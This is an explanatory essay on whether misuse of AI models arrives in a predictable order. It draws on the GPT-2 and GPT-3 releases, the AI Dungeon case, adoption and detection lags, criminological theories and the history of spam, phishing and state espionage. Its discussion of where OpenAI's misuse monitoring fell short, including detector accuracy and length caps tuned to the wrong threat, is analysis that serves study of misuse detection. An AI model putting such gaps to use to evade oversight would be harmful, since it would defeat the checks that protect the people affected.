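# Does misuse of new AI capabilities follow a predictable order, and what does early monitoring miss?

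## The question and how it arose

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm, deceive or exploit other people. Low-end misuse, such as spam, simple scams and sexual images of people who did not consent to them, needs little skill and brings money or gratification quickly. High-end misuse, such as espionage and influence operations, needs skill, organisation or patience and can do large harm. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to sway public opinion, usually through fake accounts or outlets. Warnings before the release of a new model often concern high-end misuse, while the first confirmed cases are often low-end. This could mean that misuses arrive in a regular order, or only that people notice them in a regular order, which would be much less reassuring.

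### GPT-2 and the fear of disinformation

The question took shape at OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT. In February 2019 its researchers had a language model, GPT-2, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, and they decided not to publish it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses that the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or installing malicious software). Although the list included spam, the announcement focused on the falling cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns.

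OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) in February, versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

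In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 might still change its plan to publish the largest version. It had some reason to worry. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

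When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build such a model themselves. By August it had already spoken with more than five groups that had built one.

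*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI's researchers looked for misuse of GPT-2. They monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They found a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2's first release, then fewer experiments and no successful deployments. The talk tracked media coverage of language models, which suggests that many of the posters were reacting to the news and had no project of their own. Forums reveal little about state-backed groups, which do not usually discuss their operations openly, so the researchers also consulted professional threat analysts. The analysts had seen no change in such groups' operations since GPT-2 came out.

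### What turned up instead

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers through an API, an interface that let them send text to the model and get text back while the model stayed on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this approach partly because of its experience with GPT-2. Disinformation had been a key concern then, and a company can do little about it once anyone can download the model. With an API, OpenAI could review each application before launch and cut off offenders afterwards.

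Nearly two years after GPT-3's release, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described misuse that the company had not fully anticipated. It reported that OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes well beyond political disinformation, including spam promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of the purposes, and it had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common.

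OpenAI first built its monitoring mainly to find misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes code. It also capped the length of text customers could generate, because people working for earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. Then it ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules. The company came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, since they can amplify misleading content or make it look popular. It reworked its detection around the misuse it was actually seeing. Near the end of the report, it asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

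Readers can easily read too much into this report. OpenAI said that misuse ranged far beyond disinformation, not that disinformation was absent. It published no breakdown of the "hundreds", so outsiders could not tell what share was spam or whether any of the cases were political. Racist role-play broke OpenAI's rules, but it has no obvious victim, so it is a borderline case if misuse means harming, deceiving or exploiting others.

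Still, the finding has some weight, because the company was monitoring for political content and malware but kept finding other kinds of misuse. Finding spammers would have meant little if it had been looking for them. But its monitoring was suited to long articles and could have missed an operation that used short comments. The customers were also not a random sample of offenders, since they had to apply for access and, until November 2021, wait for it. A careful political operator had good reason to avoid a service that reviewed its users, particularly when GPT-2 was free to download. A seller of fake remedies had less reason to avoid it, because losing an account would have mattered little.

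### Three readings of a quiet period

One explanation for the missing disinformation is that offenders do not want what the model offers. The threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted for the GPT-3 paper leaned this way. Nobody had convincingly shown that language models beat existing ways of producing text, they judged, and methods for controlling what a model wrote about were still at a very early stage, so the tools might not be worth a serious investment. The paper adds an argument about labour. Suppose a disinformation bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time and gibberish the other 1%. Someone still has to read everything before it goes out, and that reader limits the size of the operation however fast the machine writes. (A step that limits an operation in this way, whatever happens to the other steps, is a bottleneck.)

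The same facts also fit the view that the misuse is only delayed. If unreliable output deters offenders, better models will remove that obstacle, and OpenAI's researchers expected models to eventually become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors. The effort required was already falling. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, reported that they had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to make GPT-2 imitate extremist manifestos, but only a few sample passages in the prompt to get the same from GPT-3.

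Jack Clark, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on it in his newsletter *Import AI* in June 2024. He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and that the effects so far seemed smaller than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought they had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology. Few offenders have that much skill, and misuse spread once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people without it join in. He thought the most disruptive use was probably low-grade content produced in bulk for money, which the 2019 list had left out.

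The misuse may instead have been happening without anyone seeing it. OpenAI's researchers considered this possibility in May 2019, when they listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among the factors in their release decisions. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, but the company thought a working system would likely need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, because when most text is innocent, even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real finds. OpenAI also could not see what people did with downloaded copies of the model.

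These explanations can all be true at once for different offenders. A scammer may find the model useless, a political consultancy may be waiting for a better one, and an intelligence service may already be using it. We can distinguish the explanations by when misuse began, but not by how many cases were found during the quiet period. If offenders were uninterested, later and better investigations should find nothing that began in the quiet years. If misuse was delayed, cases should begin after some improvement in quality, price or ease of use. If it was hidden, investigators should eventually uncover operations that were running during the quiet years. The influence operations found since 2024 can be used for that test.

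### Three lags

Three separate delays come between the release of a capability and the public's first news of its misuse. The adoption lag runs from release to when offenders start using the capability in earnest. The detection lag runs from the start of the misuse to its discovery. The publication lag runs from discovery to when the public learns of it.

AI Dungeon is an early case that shows all three. It was a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup, in which a language model wrote the story around whatever the player typed. Some players used it to produce sexual stories about children. The dates come from Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

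| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Latitude launches the game on GPT-2 | Adoption lag begins |
| The game's early months | Players post online that the game sometimes writes children into sexual scenes | Adoption lag probably ends about here |
| July 2020 | Latitude adds the stronger GPT-3 | Detection lag running |
| April 2021 | A new OpenAI monitoring system finds players prompting such scenes | Detection lag ends for OpenAI |
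| May 2021 | Wired publishes the story | Publication lag ends, after about a month |

OpenAI thus took about nine months after GPT-3 arrived in the game to find a misuse that required no skill, on a service it controlled. Before then, players had complained in public, and Latitude's staff had banned some users over such content. The detection lag therefore depends on whose discovery counts, and a company's statement that it has seen no misuse covers only what has reached that company.

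Each of these delays is likely to be longer for high-end misuse. An organised group has to test a tool and fit it into existing work, and it hides what it does. Investigators who find the group may keep quiet while they trace the rest of the network. Suppose adoption takes a year, detection another year and publication six months. For two and a half years, the public record would look as if the operation had never begun. OpenAI's "so far" covered much less time, because the company wrote it in November 2019, when it released the full model and the next largest version had been public for about three months.

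### Three meanings of "order"

The claim that misuse follows an order can mean at least three things. It can mean that some kinds of misuse come before others, such as spam before propaganda. It can mean that amateurs misuse a capability first, then criminals, then states. Or it can mean that small harms come before large ones. People confuse these claims because the three orders seem to match, with amateurs sending spam, which is a nuisance, and states running propaganda, which is dangerous.

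The skill of the attackers, the kind of misuse and its severity line up poorly. According to the GPT-3 paper, phishing is extremely popular with every group of attackers, from the least skilled to state-sponsored teams, because it costs little and yields a lot. An early wave of AI-written phishing would therefore be almost no help in identifying who had adopted the technology. Skill did not predict severity in the case of AI Dungeon. Its players were amateurs using a new product in its first months, yet OpenAI treated what they produced as among the clearest violations it had met and demanded immediate action. OpenAI's 2022 report does not establish an order of actors either, because the company did not identify the people behind the medical spam. The report is at most evidence about kinds of misuse, and it covers only those OpenAI caught on its own service, with no dates to put them in sequence.

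### Why the answer matters

Companies base release decisions partly on the misuse they have seen so far. OpenAI counted how little misuse it saw in 2019 as a reason to release the full GPT-2. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, it cited progress with its safeguards, and it later said it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. If high-end misuse is slow to appear or hidden, such confidence can be premature. A company that offers its model through an API can still correct the mistake by withdrawing access, but the maker of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, can neither monitor how people use it nor recall it.

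If misuse followed a dependable order, a company could treat a wave of spam as an early warning and prepare safeguards against whatever usually comes next. Otherwise, monitors that engineers build around last year's cases may target the wrong misuse, as the cap on text length did.

Excessive caution has downsides too. Clark suspected that the slow release of GPT-2 had provoked other groups into building and publishing copies. He also warned against using imagined future harms to justify current policy, because forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. He remained confident in one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor how AI spreads and affects society.

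## Theories of why some misuses come first

Criminologists, security researchers and political scientists have proposed explanations for why some misuses might come before others, most of them with other technologies in mind. They disagree about who would misuse a technology first. Some start with what makes a product worth an offender's effort, others with who can afford it.

### The life cycle of a product

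In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a 1998 report for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke argued that opportunity matters at least as much to crime as the character of offenders. A theft needs a likely offender, a suitable target and nobody present who might step in. Crime can rise without more offenders if there are more suitable targets. In their account of the burglary wave of the 1960s and 1970s, the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale.

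One theory ties theft to four stages in the life of a mass-produced good. In the innovation stage, the product is expensive and awkward, and few people want it. Early home video players, for instance, had few films to go with them, so thieves had little reason to take one. In the growth stage, the product becomes cheaper, lighter and easier to use, more people want it, and thefts accelerate. In the mass-market stage, theft becomes endemic. In the saturation stage, nearly everyone who wants the product has it, the price has dropped, and thefts decline. By 1998, for example, a calculator cost a few dollars and could usually be left safely on a desk with the door open.

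GPT-2 in 2019 looks like a product in the innovation stage, because people had to run it themselves and train it further for particular uses. Jack Clark later remarked that misuse spread with simple interfaces such as ChatGPT, which fits the move into the growth stage.

However, Felson and Clarke were explaining why people steal a product, and someone who misuses an AI model uses it as a tool. The early stages of the life cycle still apply, because an expensive and awkward tool puts off criminals as well as everyone else, which gives reason to expect little misuse at first. The last stage does not apply, because thieves lose interest in calculators when a cheap calculator has no resale value, but a fraudster who writes letters with a language model is better off when the model costs nothing. The life cycle therefore gives no reason to expect misuse of a tool to decline later.

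The four-stage model also explains little about which misuse comes first. Felson and Clarke argued that opportunities are specific to each crime. Joyriders in the US favoured American-built cars with plenty of acceleration, thieves who wanted parts favoured Volkswagens with good radios, and thieves who wanted cars to resell took Porsches and Mercedes. By the same reasoning, misuse of one AI model should follow a separate curve for each purpose, and the four stages do not show which curve starts first.

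Ken Pease, a British criminologist, described a related pattern that covers tools of crime as well as its targets. Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* explains that designers create a product without thinking about crime, offenders exploit it in a "crime harvest", and the makers then add security devices or inconvenient procedures. Mobile phones went through this cycle. Ekblom's other examples include wheeled rubbish bins, which burglars used to climb garden walls and hide loot, and a universal spanner that undid the odd-shaped bolts protecting fittings in public buildings.

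The crime harvest theory predicts that misuse will be heaviest between release and repair, and that it will appear where designers did not expect it. The medical spam and racist role-play that surprised OpenAI fit the second prediction. But this pattern is partly a result of which cases get counted, since misuse that a company expected and blocked is left out.

### A test with stolen game consoles

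Few researchers have tested the life cycle against data. *Explaining offenders' longitudinal product-specific target selection* (Quinn, Clare and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found only four studies of how changing prices affect thefts of particular consumer goods, along with two on changing ownership. The results were mixed.

Their own test used police records of eight types of game console stolen in home burglaries in Western Australia between 2012 and 2019. They compared the number of incidents each month with three measures. They estimated a console's value from second-hand prices in old British online adverts, and the number available to steal from worldwide sales, less an allowance for broken machines. They estimated demand from Google searches in Western Australia, and took it as a sign of how easily a thief could sell the console.

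Thefts of a console rose and fell with demand for it, even after the researchers allowed for price and availability. When they compared consoles without following them over time, both price and demand were linked to theft. This supports the idea that thieves follow the market and lose interest as a product dates. However, the evidence is correlational and relies on rough proxies. British adverts and worldwide sales may not match what Australian burglars find in a house or the price they can get for it.

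The study is less help with the quiet first stage, which matters most here. Quinn and colleagues point out that new consoles largely skip this stage because buyers already know what a console is and want the latest one at once. Each console model has a short life, while consoles as a category stay in the growth and mass-market stages for years. If AI models behave in the same way, the lull after GPT-2 occurred because the product was unfamiliar. Later releases should not be followed by a similar lull, because offenders who already have a use for a language model can start using a better one the day it comes out.

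*Understanding Theft of 'Hot Products'*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, warns that thefts may peak some time after sales do. Researchers have found that copper thefts lag behind copper prices, but the sales figures needed to measure a similar delay for consumer goods are hard to get. The guide also distinguishes the number of thefts from the rate per item in circulation. Thieves take many mobile phones partly because there are so many to take. Similarly, a rise in the number of AI scams after a popular release could mean that the model attracts offenders, or merely that it has more users of every kind.

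### Crime as a business with no investors

In *Silicon den* (2021), Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat online criminals as entrepreneurs and try to explain why defenders are often ineffective. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they list the factors that decide whether a new crime grows: preconditions that create the opportunity, barriers to entry, ways to scale up, bottlenecks, competition from rivals or defenders, and saturation.

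All six can be applied to web spam, the manipulation of web pages to raise their ranking in a search engine's results. *Web Spam, Propaganda and Trust*, a 2005 workshop paper by Metaxas and DeStefano, provides the history.

Search spam depended on people trusting search engines and, 85% of the time, looking no further than the first ten results, which made a place among those ten worth money. It was also easy to start, because early engines ranked a page by the rare words it shared with the search, and a spammer only had to fill a page with rare words. Search companies kept their ranking formulas secret, but spammers worked them out by experiment.

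Search engines then began to count links to a site as votes for it, and Lycos became popular with this method around 1996. Spammers responded with link farms, which were clusters of their own sites that all linked to one another. They could expand these farms by filling the sites with much the same content. Specialist companies also sold link farming to businesses that did not want to learn how to do it.

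In 1998 Google's PageRank method gave more weight to links from well-regarded sites. This created a bottleneck for spammers, who could make any number of pages but now needed links from sites with a good reputation. Some got them by building good sites on unrelated subjects and using those to promote their other pages. Defences were weak partly because the people spam misled could not recognise it. In one study that Metaxas and DeStefano cite, two out of three college students consistently failed to tell facts from advertising claims. Search spam is bound to saturate, because a search has only ten top places and spammers beyond that number compete with each other. Even so, one estimate put spam at 8% or more of the pages search engines had indexed.

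The bottleneck is the part that matters most for AI. How useful the same capability is to an offender depends on which step is holding the operation back. A language model would have been of little use to a spammer in 1996, who could copy the same text across a whole link farm. It would have been much more useful after 1998, because somebody had to write the respectable sites.

One observation by Anderson and colleagues implies an order, though they do not offer a timetable. Criminals cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so they have to pay for new products out of their profits. In the blog's words, they are trying to run a technology company "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Crimes that pay from the first week should therefore come before crimes that need a year of development. Intelligence services do not face this constraint, because they have budgets whether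 or not their operations earn money. The theory thus explains why simple scams precede elaborate ones among criminals, but not where misuse by states falls in the order.

### The gap before defenders respond

DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, place political operators after spammers and scammers. They argue that a new technology creates new ways of catching attention before platforms have rules or detectors for them. Spammers and scammers are often among the first to use the technology because they can make money in that gap. Their profits shrink once defenders understand what is happening and respond. DiResta and Goldstein add that people seeking money have long used tactics that political manipulators later used. Their study found spammers and scammers already using AI images while much of the research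 was still about politics.

The argument explains why spammers come early better than why propagandists come late, because a platform without defences is open to both. It accounts for the full order only if spammers also value speed more. This is plausible, since spammers make money each month that a platform has no filters, while a propaganda office may want accounts that last for years. But a propaganda office would also want to move quickly if an election were three weeks away.

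DiResta and Goldstein give the example of the Macedonian teenagers who, in 2016, used eye-catching "fake news" on Facebook to draw readers to websites full of advertising. The teenagers wanted money, but the content that made them notorious was political. Sorting misuse by motive makes this case spam, while sorting it by content makes it disinformation, so the same events can support or contradict the claim that spam came first.

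DiResta and Goldstein cite Metaxas and DeStefano in support, but that paper makes a different point, matching each generation of web spam to a classic propaganda technique. Stuffing a page with keywords resembles "glittering generalities", the use of attractive words without evidence. A link farm resembles the bandwagon, which persuades people that everyone else has joined. Using a respected site to promote an unrelated one resembles a testimonial from a celebrity who knows nothing about the subject.

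The comparison shows that spammers and propagandists exploit trust in similar ways, but not that political groups took up link farms after spammers had tried them. If anything, propagandists came first, because the Institute for Propaganda Analysis had described their techniques around the start of the Second World War, half a century before search engine spam was possible.

The history of search engines gives some idea of how long an opening for misuse lasts. About two years passed between Lycos's success with link counting and the arrival of PageRank, and during that time link farms faced no comparable obstacle. An organisation that needed two years to approve a new tactic would have missed the opening.

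### Money and organisation

In other theories, the largest organisations come first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

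Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of the falling cost of training a model. Under the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. Under the performance effect, everyone gets a better model for the same money, including those already ahead. They imagine a capability that appears once a model is good enough. The largest investors reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals and small groups. By the time individuals have it, the largest investors have better models.

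How long that lead lasts depends on how much extra quality is worth. Latecomers catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that this will happen more generally, because each additional dollar of training buys less improvement, so cheaply trained models approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns could narrow the gap, but they expect leaders to keep an advantage where only relative performance counts, including in the competition for a fixed pool of audience attention, which influence operations also compete for.

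The model seems to predict that states will misuse new capabilities first and amateurs last. But it describes who can train capable AI models, and most leading developers are companies with no wish to commit the crimes in question. It also assumes that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company can give others access, and that publishing an AI model's parameters spreads its capabilities fully and irreversibly. When a company opens an AI model to the public, a spammer and a foreign ministry can get it on the same day. The predicted order by wealth then holds only for capabilities that companies withhold and that a state can build or steal.

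In 2010, the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out a theory of how armed forces take up innovations. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book of that name, a state or group needs both the financial means to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can absorb the changes in recruiting, training or operations that the technology requires.

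The two requirements can favour different organisations. Rich ones have the advantage when a technology is expensive but fits existing routines, and flexible ones, however poor, have it when a technology is cheap but disrupts them. Suicide bombing is cheap and disruptive, so the theory predicts that rigid groups will be slow to adopt it. A chatbot subscription is also cheap. If a propaganda office has to retrain its writers, rewrite its approval rules and satisfy its security department before using one, a teenager with a spam website will be well ahead of it, for reasons unrelated to filters or profits.

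### When switching pays

A simple inequality puts these considerations on one scale. Let O be what an offender expects to gain in a year from the old method, and N the expected gain in the first year with a new tool. Let S be the one-off cost of switching and R the expected loss from any added risk, such as exposure or closed accounts. The offender adopts the tool when

N − S − R > O

Felson and Clarke recommend preventing crime by changing the same factors, so that offenders see it as harder, riskier and less rewarding.

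The numbers in the table are invented and are in thousands of dollars. For a state propaganda office, they represent what its managers would pay for the effect. The new tool writes text and raises everyone's gain by 30%. The spammer sends the text unread, but the fraud gang and the propaganda office must have someone check each message before it goes out.

| | Spammer | Fraud gang | Propaganda office |
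|---|---|---|---|
| Old method (O) | 50 | 400 | 1,000 |
| New tool, with checking (N) | 65 | 520 | 1,300 |
| Switching cost (S) | 5 | 100 | 350 |
| Added risk (R) | 5 | 60 | 250 |
| Advantage of switching (N − S − R − O) | +5 | −40 | −300 |
| New tool, without checking (N) | 65 | 640 | 2,000 |
| Advantage of switching, without checking | +5 | +80 | +400 |

As long as people have to check the text, only the spammer switches. The gang would switch only if the tool raised its gain by more than 40%, and the office only if the tool raised its gain by more than 60%. If the tool improves at the same pace for everyone, the spammer switches first, then the gang, then the office. Fear of exposure explains only part of the office's delay, because even with no added risk, switching would leave it with 950 instead of 1,000.

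Now suppose the text becomes reliable enough to send unread. This removes the human reader, the bottleneck that OpenAI's researchers pointed to in the GPT-3 paper. The spammer gains nothing from this change because it never checked its text. The gang can handle more victims until it runs short of people to receive the stolen money. The office doubles its gain. All three now profit from switching, but the earlier order is reversed. The office benefits most and the spammer least, both in dollars and as a share of the old gain (40% for the office, 20% for the gang and 10% for the spammer).

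Propaganda now comes first if the offender with the most to gain moves fastest. But the inequality shows only whether switching is worthwhile, not how long it takes. An office that stands to gain 400 may still spend a year getting permission, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

The same arithmetic shows the time gap. If better filters cut the spammer's gain with the new tool from 65 to 58, a newcomer would be left with 48 after switching costs and risk. That is less than the 50 from the old method, so the newcomer would not switch. A spammer who switched a year earlier has already paid the switching cost and is left with 53, so that spammer keeps using the new tool. Defenders can therefore deter newcomers without stopping those who switched early.

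### Which theories could turn out wrong

The inequality's weakness is that different invented numbers would have given a different order. If an analyst infers the gains from what offenders did, the inequality fits any outcome, because the analyst will assume that every gang that switched expected to profit and that no other gang did. It makes a prediction only if someone estimates the gains, costs and risks beforehand.

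The entrepreneurship model has the same problem. When a crime fails to grow, an analyst can always find a barrier or bottleneck to blame afterwards. Anderson and colleagues fairly say only that their approach may help predict which crimes will succeed. A stronger test would be to name the bottleneck in advance and predict that improving any other step will change little. The crime harvest is weaker still as a forecast because it has no deadline. If offenders ignore a badly protected product for five years, its supporters can still say that the crimes will come later.

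Horowitz's theory is testable in principle, but the result depends on how researchers measure an organisation's flexibility. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups because he considered older groups more rigid. Critics in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of history and international security, argued that size was the better measure. Unless researchers choose a measure before they look at which groups adopted what, they can switch measures to make the theory fit.

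Some of the theories do rule something out:

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Product life cycle | Little misuse of an unfamiliar product, then a rapid rise as it becomes cheap and easy to use | Heavy misuse while the product is still costly and awkward |
| Time gap | People after money adopt a new tactic before political operators | Political operators repeatedly using new tactics first |
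| Diffusion by resources | The largest investors reach each capability first | Small groups repeatedly training models with new capabilities first |
| Adoption capacity | Flexible groups lead when a tool is cheap but disruptive | Rigid organisations adopting such tools as fast as flexible ones |

To test the time-gap and life-cycle theories, researchers need to know when offenders began to use a tool, but the public record usually gives the date the misuse was discovered. Influence operations probably take longer to detect than spam, so discovery dates alone favour the time-gap theory even if it is false.

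A cheap model released to everyone at once would make a good comparison, because wealthier groups would have no head start. If spammers still began first, based on dates from accounts and messages rather than press reports, their speed or flexibility would be the likelier cause. If political operators began just as early, the usual order would seem more likely to reflect when each misuse is detected than when it begins.

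## The record of spam, phishing and ransomware

Spam, phishing and ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) each go back more than thirty years, long enough to see what followed the first cases. The dates need checking, because histories often give the year when someone named or reported a misuse rather than the year it began.

### Spam

On 3 May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), emailed an advertisement for a new computer to users of ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd* calls this the earliest known case of spam. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) puts the number of recipients at over 400. Brad Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* says Thuerk was trying to reach every ARPANET address on the west coast. Email had worked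 across the network since 1971, so this misuse took about seven years to appear.

Nothing technical stopped anyone from repeating Thuerk's spam, yet Templeton writes that no significant spam followed for many years. ARPANET's rules allowed only research and education, and the agency that ran the network made a stern call to Thuerk's boss. In the previous section's inequality, switching took almost no effort, but the added risk was high for anyone whose employer could get such a call. The rules may not be the only reason, since the few hundred computer researchers on the network were a poor market for most products.

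In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised help with the US green card lottery to more than 6,000 Usenet groups. Ferrara calls this the first mass email campaign, though Usenet was a system of public message boards. The firm went out of business and Canter lost his licence to practise law, but this did not deter others. The internet now had a much larger public, and no single operator could call a spammer's employer to complain.

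Mail companies responded with shared blocklists of computers known to send spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) argue in *Spamalytics* that blocklists pushed spammers into sending through other people's computers, which led to the large modern botnets, networks of infected machines that an offender controls remotely. Spammers also responded to filters that recognised repeated text, by writing software to vary each message and by sending more messages. One estimate put the total at over 120 billion spam messages a day by 2008.

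### What the Storm botnet earned

Kanich and colleagues also infiltrated a botnet called Storm to test whether spam paid. Storm's owners sent orders to "proxy" machines, which passed them to the "worker" machines that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own computers, which Storm then used as proxies, and altered some of the orders passing through them. They replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where they could count the visitors.

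One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Two others tried to spread Storm itself by offering a program disguised as postcard software.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
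| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign sent more than 12 million messages for each sale. The researchers took no payments on their site, so they counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale. At an average of nearly $100 each, the 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or about $7.90 per million messages. If the pharmacy kept half, as was common, the spammer would have earned about $3.90 per million.

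Hired spammers charged just under $80 to send a million messages, about twenty times too much for this pharmacy campaign to break even. Paper advertising cost at least $250,000 per million. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, because both kinds of campaign used nearly the same address lists. Sending it themselves cost the owners very little, since their victims supplied the computers and connections. People ran the disguised program roughly 50 to 70 times as often as they tried to buy from the pharmacy, so the owners could use spam to replace machines that Storm lost.

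Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which put the whole pharmacy campaign's income at around $9,500 on an active day. An IBM researcher had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". The $9,500 estimate rests on only 28 sales from one botnet, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates elsewhere. But an error of a few sales would not bring the estimate anywhere near millions a day.

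### A sequence of platforms

Ferrara lists the years in which other kinds of spam began: instant messages in 1997, search engines in 1998, wikis in 2001, product reviews in 2005, text messages in 2007, social bots (software-run accounts that pose as people) in 2010 and false news in 2016. At first sight, the list shows a shift from advertising to politics.

Much of that sequence follows the arrival of new platforms, since nobody could run a social bot before there were social networks. Some dates are also doubtful. The link farms described in the previous section were a response to a ranking method from around 1996, so search spam cannot have begun in 1998. Ferrara also counts false news as spam, while other historians might classify it as propaganda and date it much earlier.

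### Phishing begins with teenagers

In 1994 a few young hackers on America Online (AOL), an American internet service, began posing as its staff to trick new subscribers out of their passwords and card numbers. One of them, Rekouche, who was 16 at the time, writes in *Early Phishing* (2011) that the group mainly wanted free and anonymous access to AOL. They sent messages by hand to people in the chat rooms where AOL placed new members, and AOL usually closed the sender's account within five minutes.

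Those five minutes limited how many people one attacker could reach. In January 1995 Rekouche added an automatic version to AOHell, a program for hacking AOL. The user picked a ready-made message and opened the list of people in a chat room, and the program messaged each of them in turn. One person could now reach 200 to 300 people before AOL closed the account. AOHell also came with instructions for beginners. People used it in thousands of attacks during 1995, and by September there were dozens of similar programs. Most of the users were teenagers who did it for fun and for status among their friends.

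AOL could see what was happening, but Rekouche writes that it gave customers little or no warning in 1994 and for most of 1995. Some subscribers discovered the theft when they could not log in because a thief was already using their account, and others when they received a large bill. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025), a study of phishing by text message, dates media warnings to 1997, about two years after AOHell added its phishing feature. It also dates the word "phishing" to 1996, but the word was already on AOHell's screens in January 1995.

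Organised criminals took over later. Rekouche places the change roughly in the early 2000s, when phishers began using more sophisticated methods to steal from people and banks. The study of text-message phishing dates the use of bulk email for phishing to 2001. The teenagers had already been stealing card numbers in 1994, so the change was in who did the stealing, how many people they could reach and how much they took from each victim.

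### Did espionage come after fraud?

In June 2005 Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre warned that someone was sending infected emails to British organisations. Most of the targets were government institutions, eWeek reported. About three weeks later US-CERT, part of the American government, issued a similar alert, *Targeted Trojan Email Attacks* (2005). The emails seemed to come from colleagues and often mentioned the recipient's work. Opening the attachment installed a program that could copy documents and send them to the attacker. US-CERT warned that these attacks were hard to detect and distinguished them from ordinary phishing, which went to people at random.

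Loose Wire Blog's *Is The West Under Attack?* (2005) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which officials said targeted phishing attacks had begun at least two years earlier and had reached dozens of countries. On that evidence, the use of targeted phishing for espionage began no later than 2003. Many timelines date targeted phishing to 2005, when officials issued warnings about it, which is about four years after criminals began phishing by bulk email. The earlier date reduces that gap to two years at most, and there may have been no gap at all.

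It was less clear who was responsible. A law-enforcement official told the *Journal* that investigators suspected the computers involved were mostly in China, but Loose Wire Blog pointed out that outsiders often sent spam through badly secured Chinese machines. A consultant at Sophos, a security company that had helped the British analyse the attacks, saw nothing in the malicious programs to suggest a single campaign.

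*The snooping dragon* (Nagaraja and Anderson, 2009) documents a much clearer case. The Dalai Lama's office in India had emailed an invitation to a foreign diplomat. Before the office could follow up by telephone, the Chinese government warned the diplomat's staff not to go ahead. Nagaraja travelled to India in September 2008 and found malicious software sending the office's files to servers in China's Sichuan province. The attackers had sent monks emails that seemed to come from other monks. They had also stolen genuine messages in transit and replaced the attachments with infected ones.

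The report appeared in March 2009, six months after Nagaraja's visit. Without the warning to the diplomat, the spying might have continued much longer. Nagaraja and Anderson thought the attackers had made a mistake by using secret information for such a minor purpose. Anderson reported on Light Blue Touchpaper that researchers in Toronto then examined one of the control servers and found that the attackers controlled hundreds of other computers, many in government agencies in countries including India and Vietnam.

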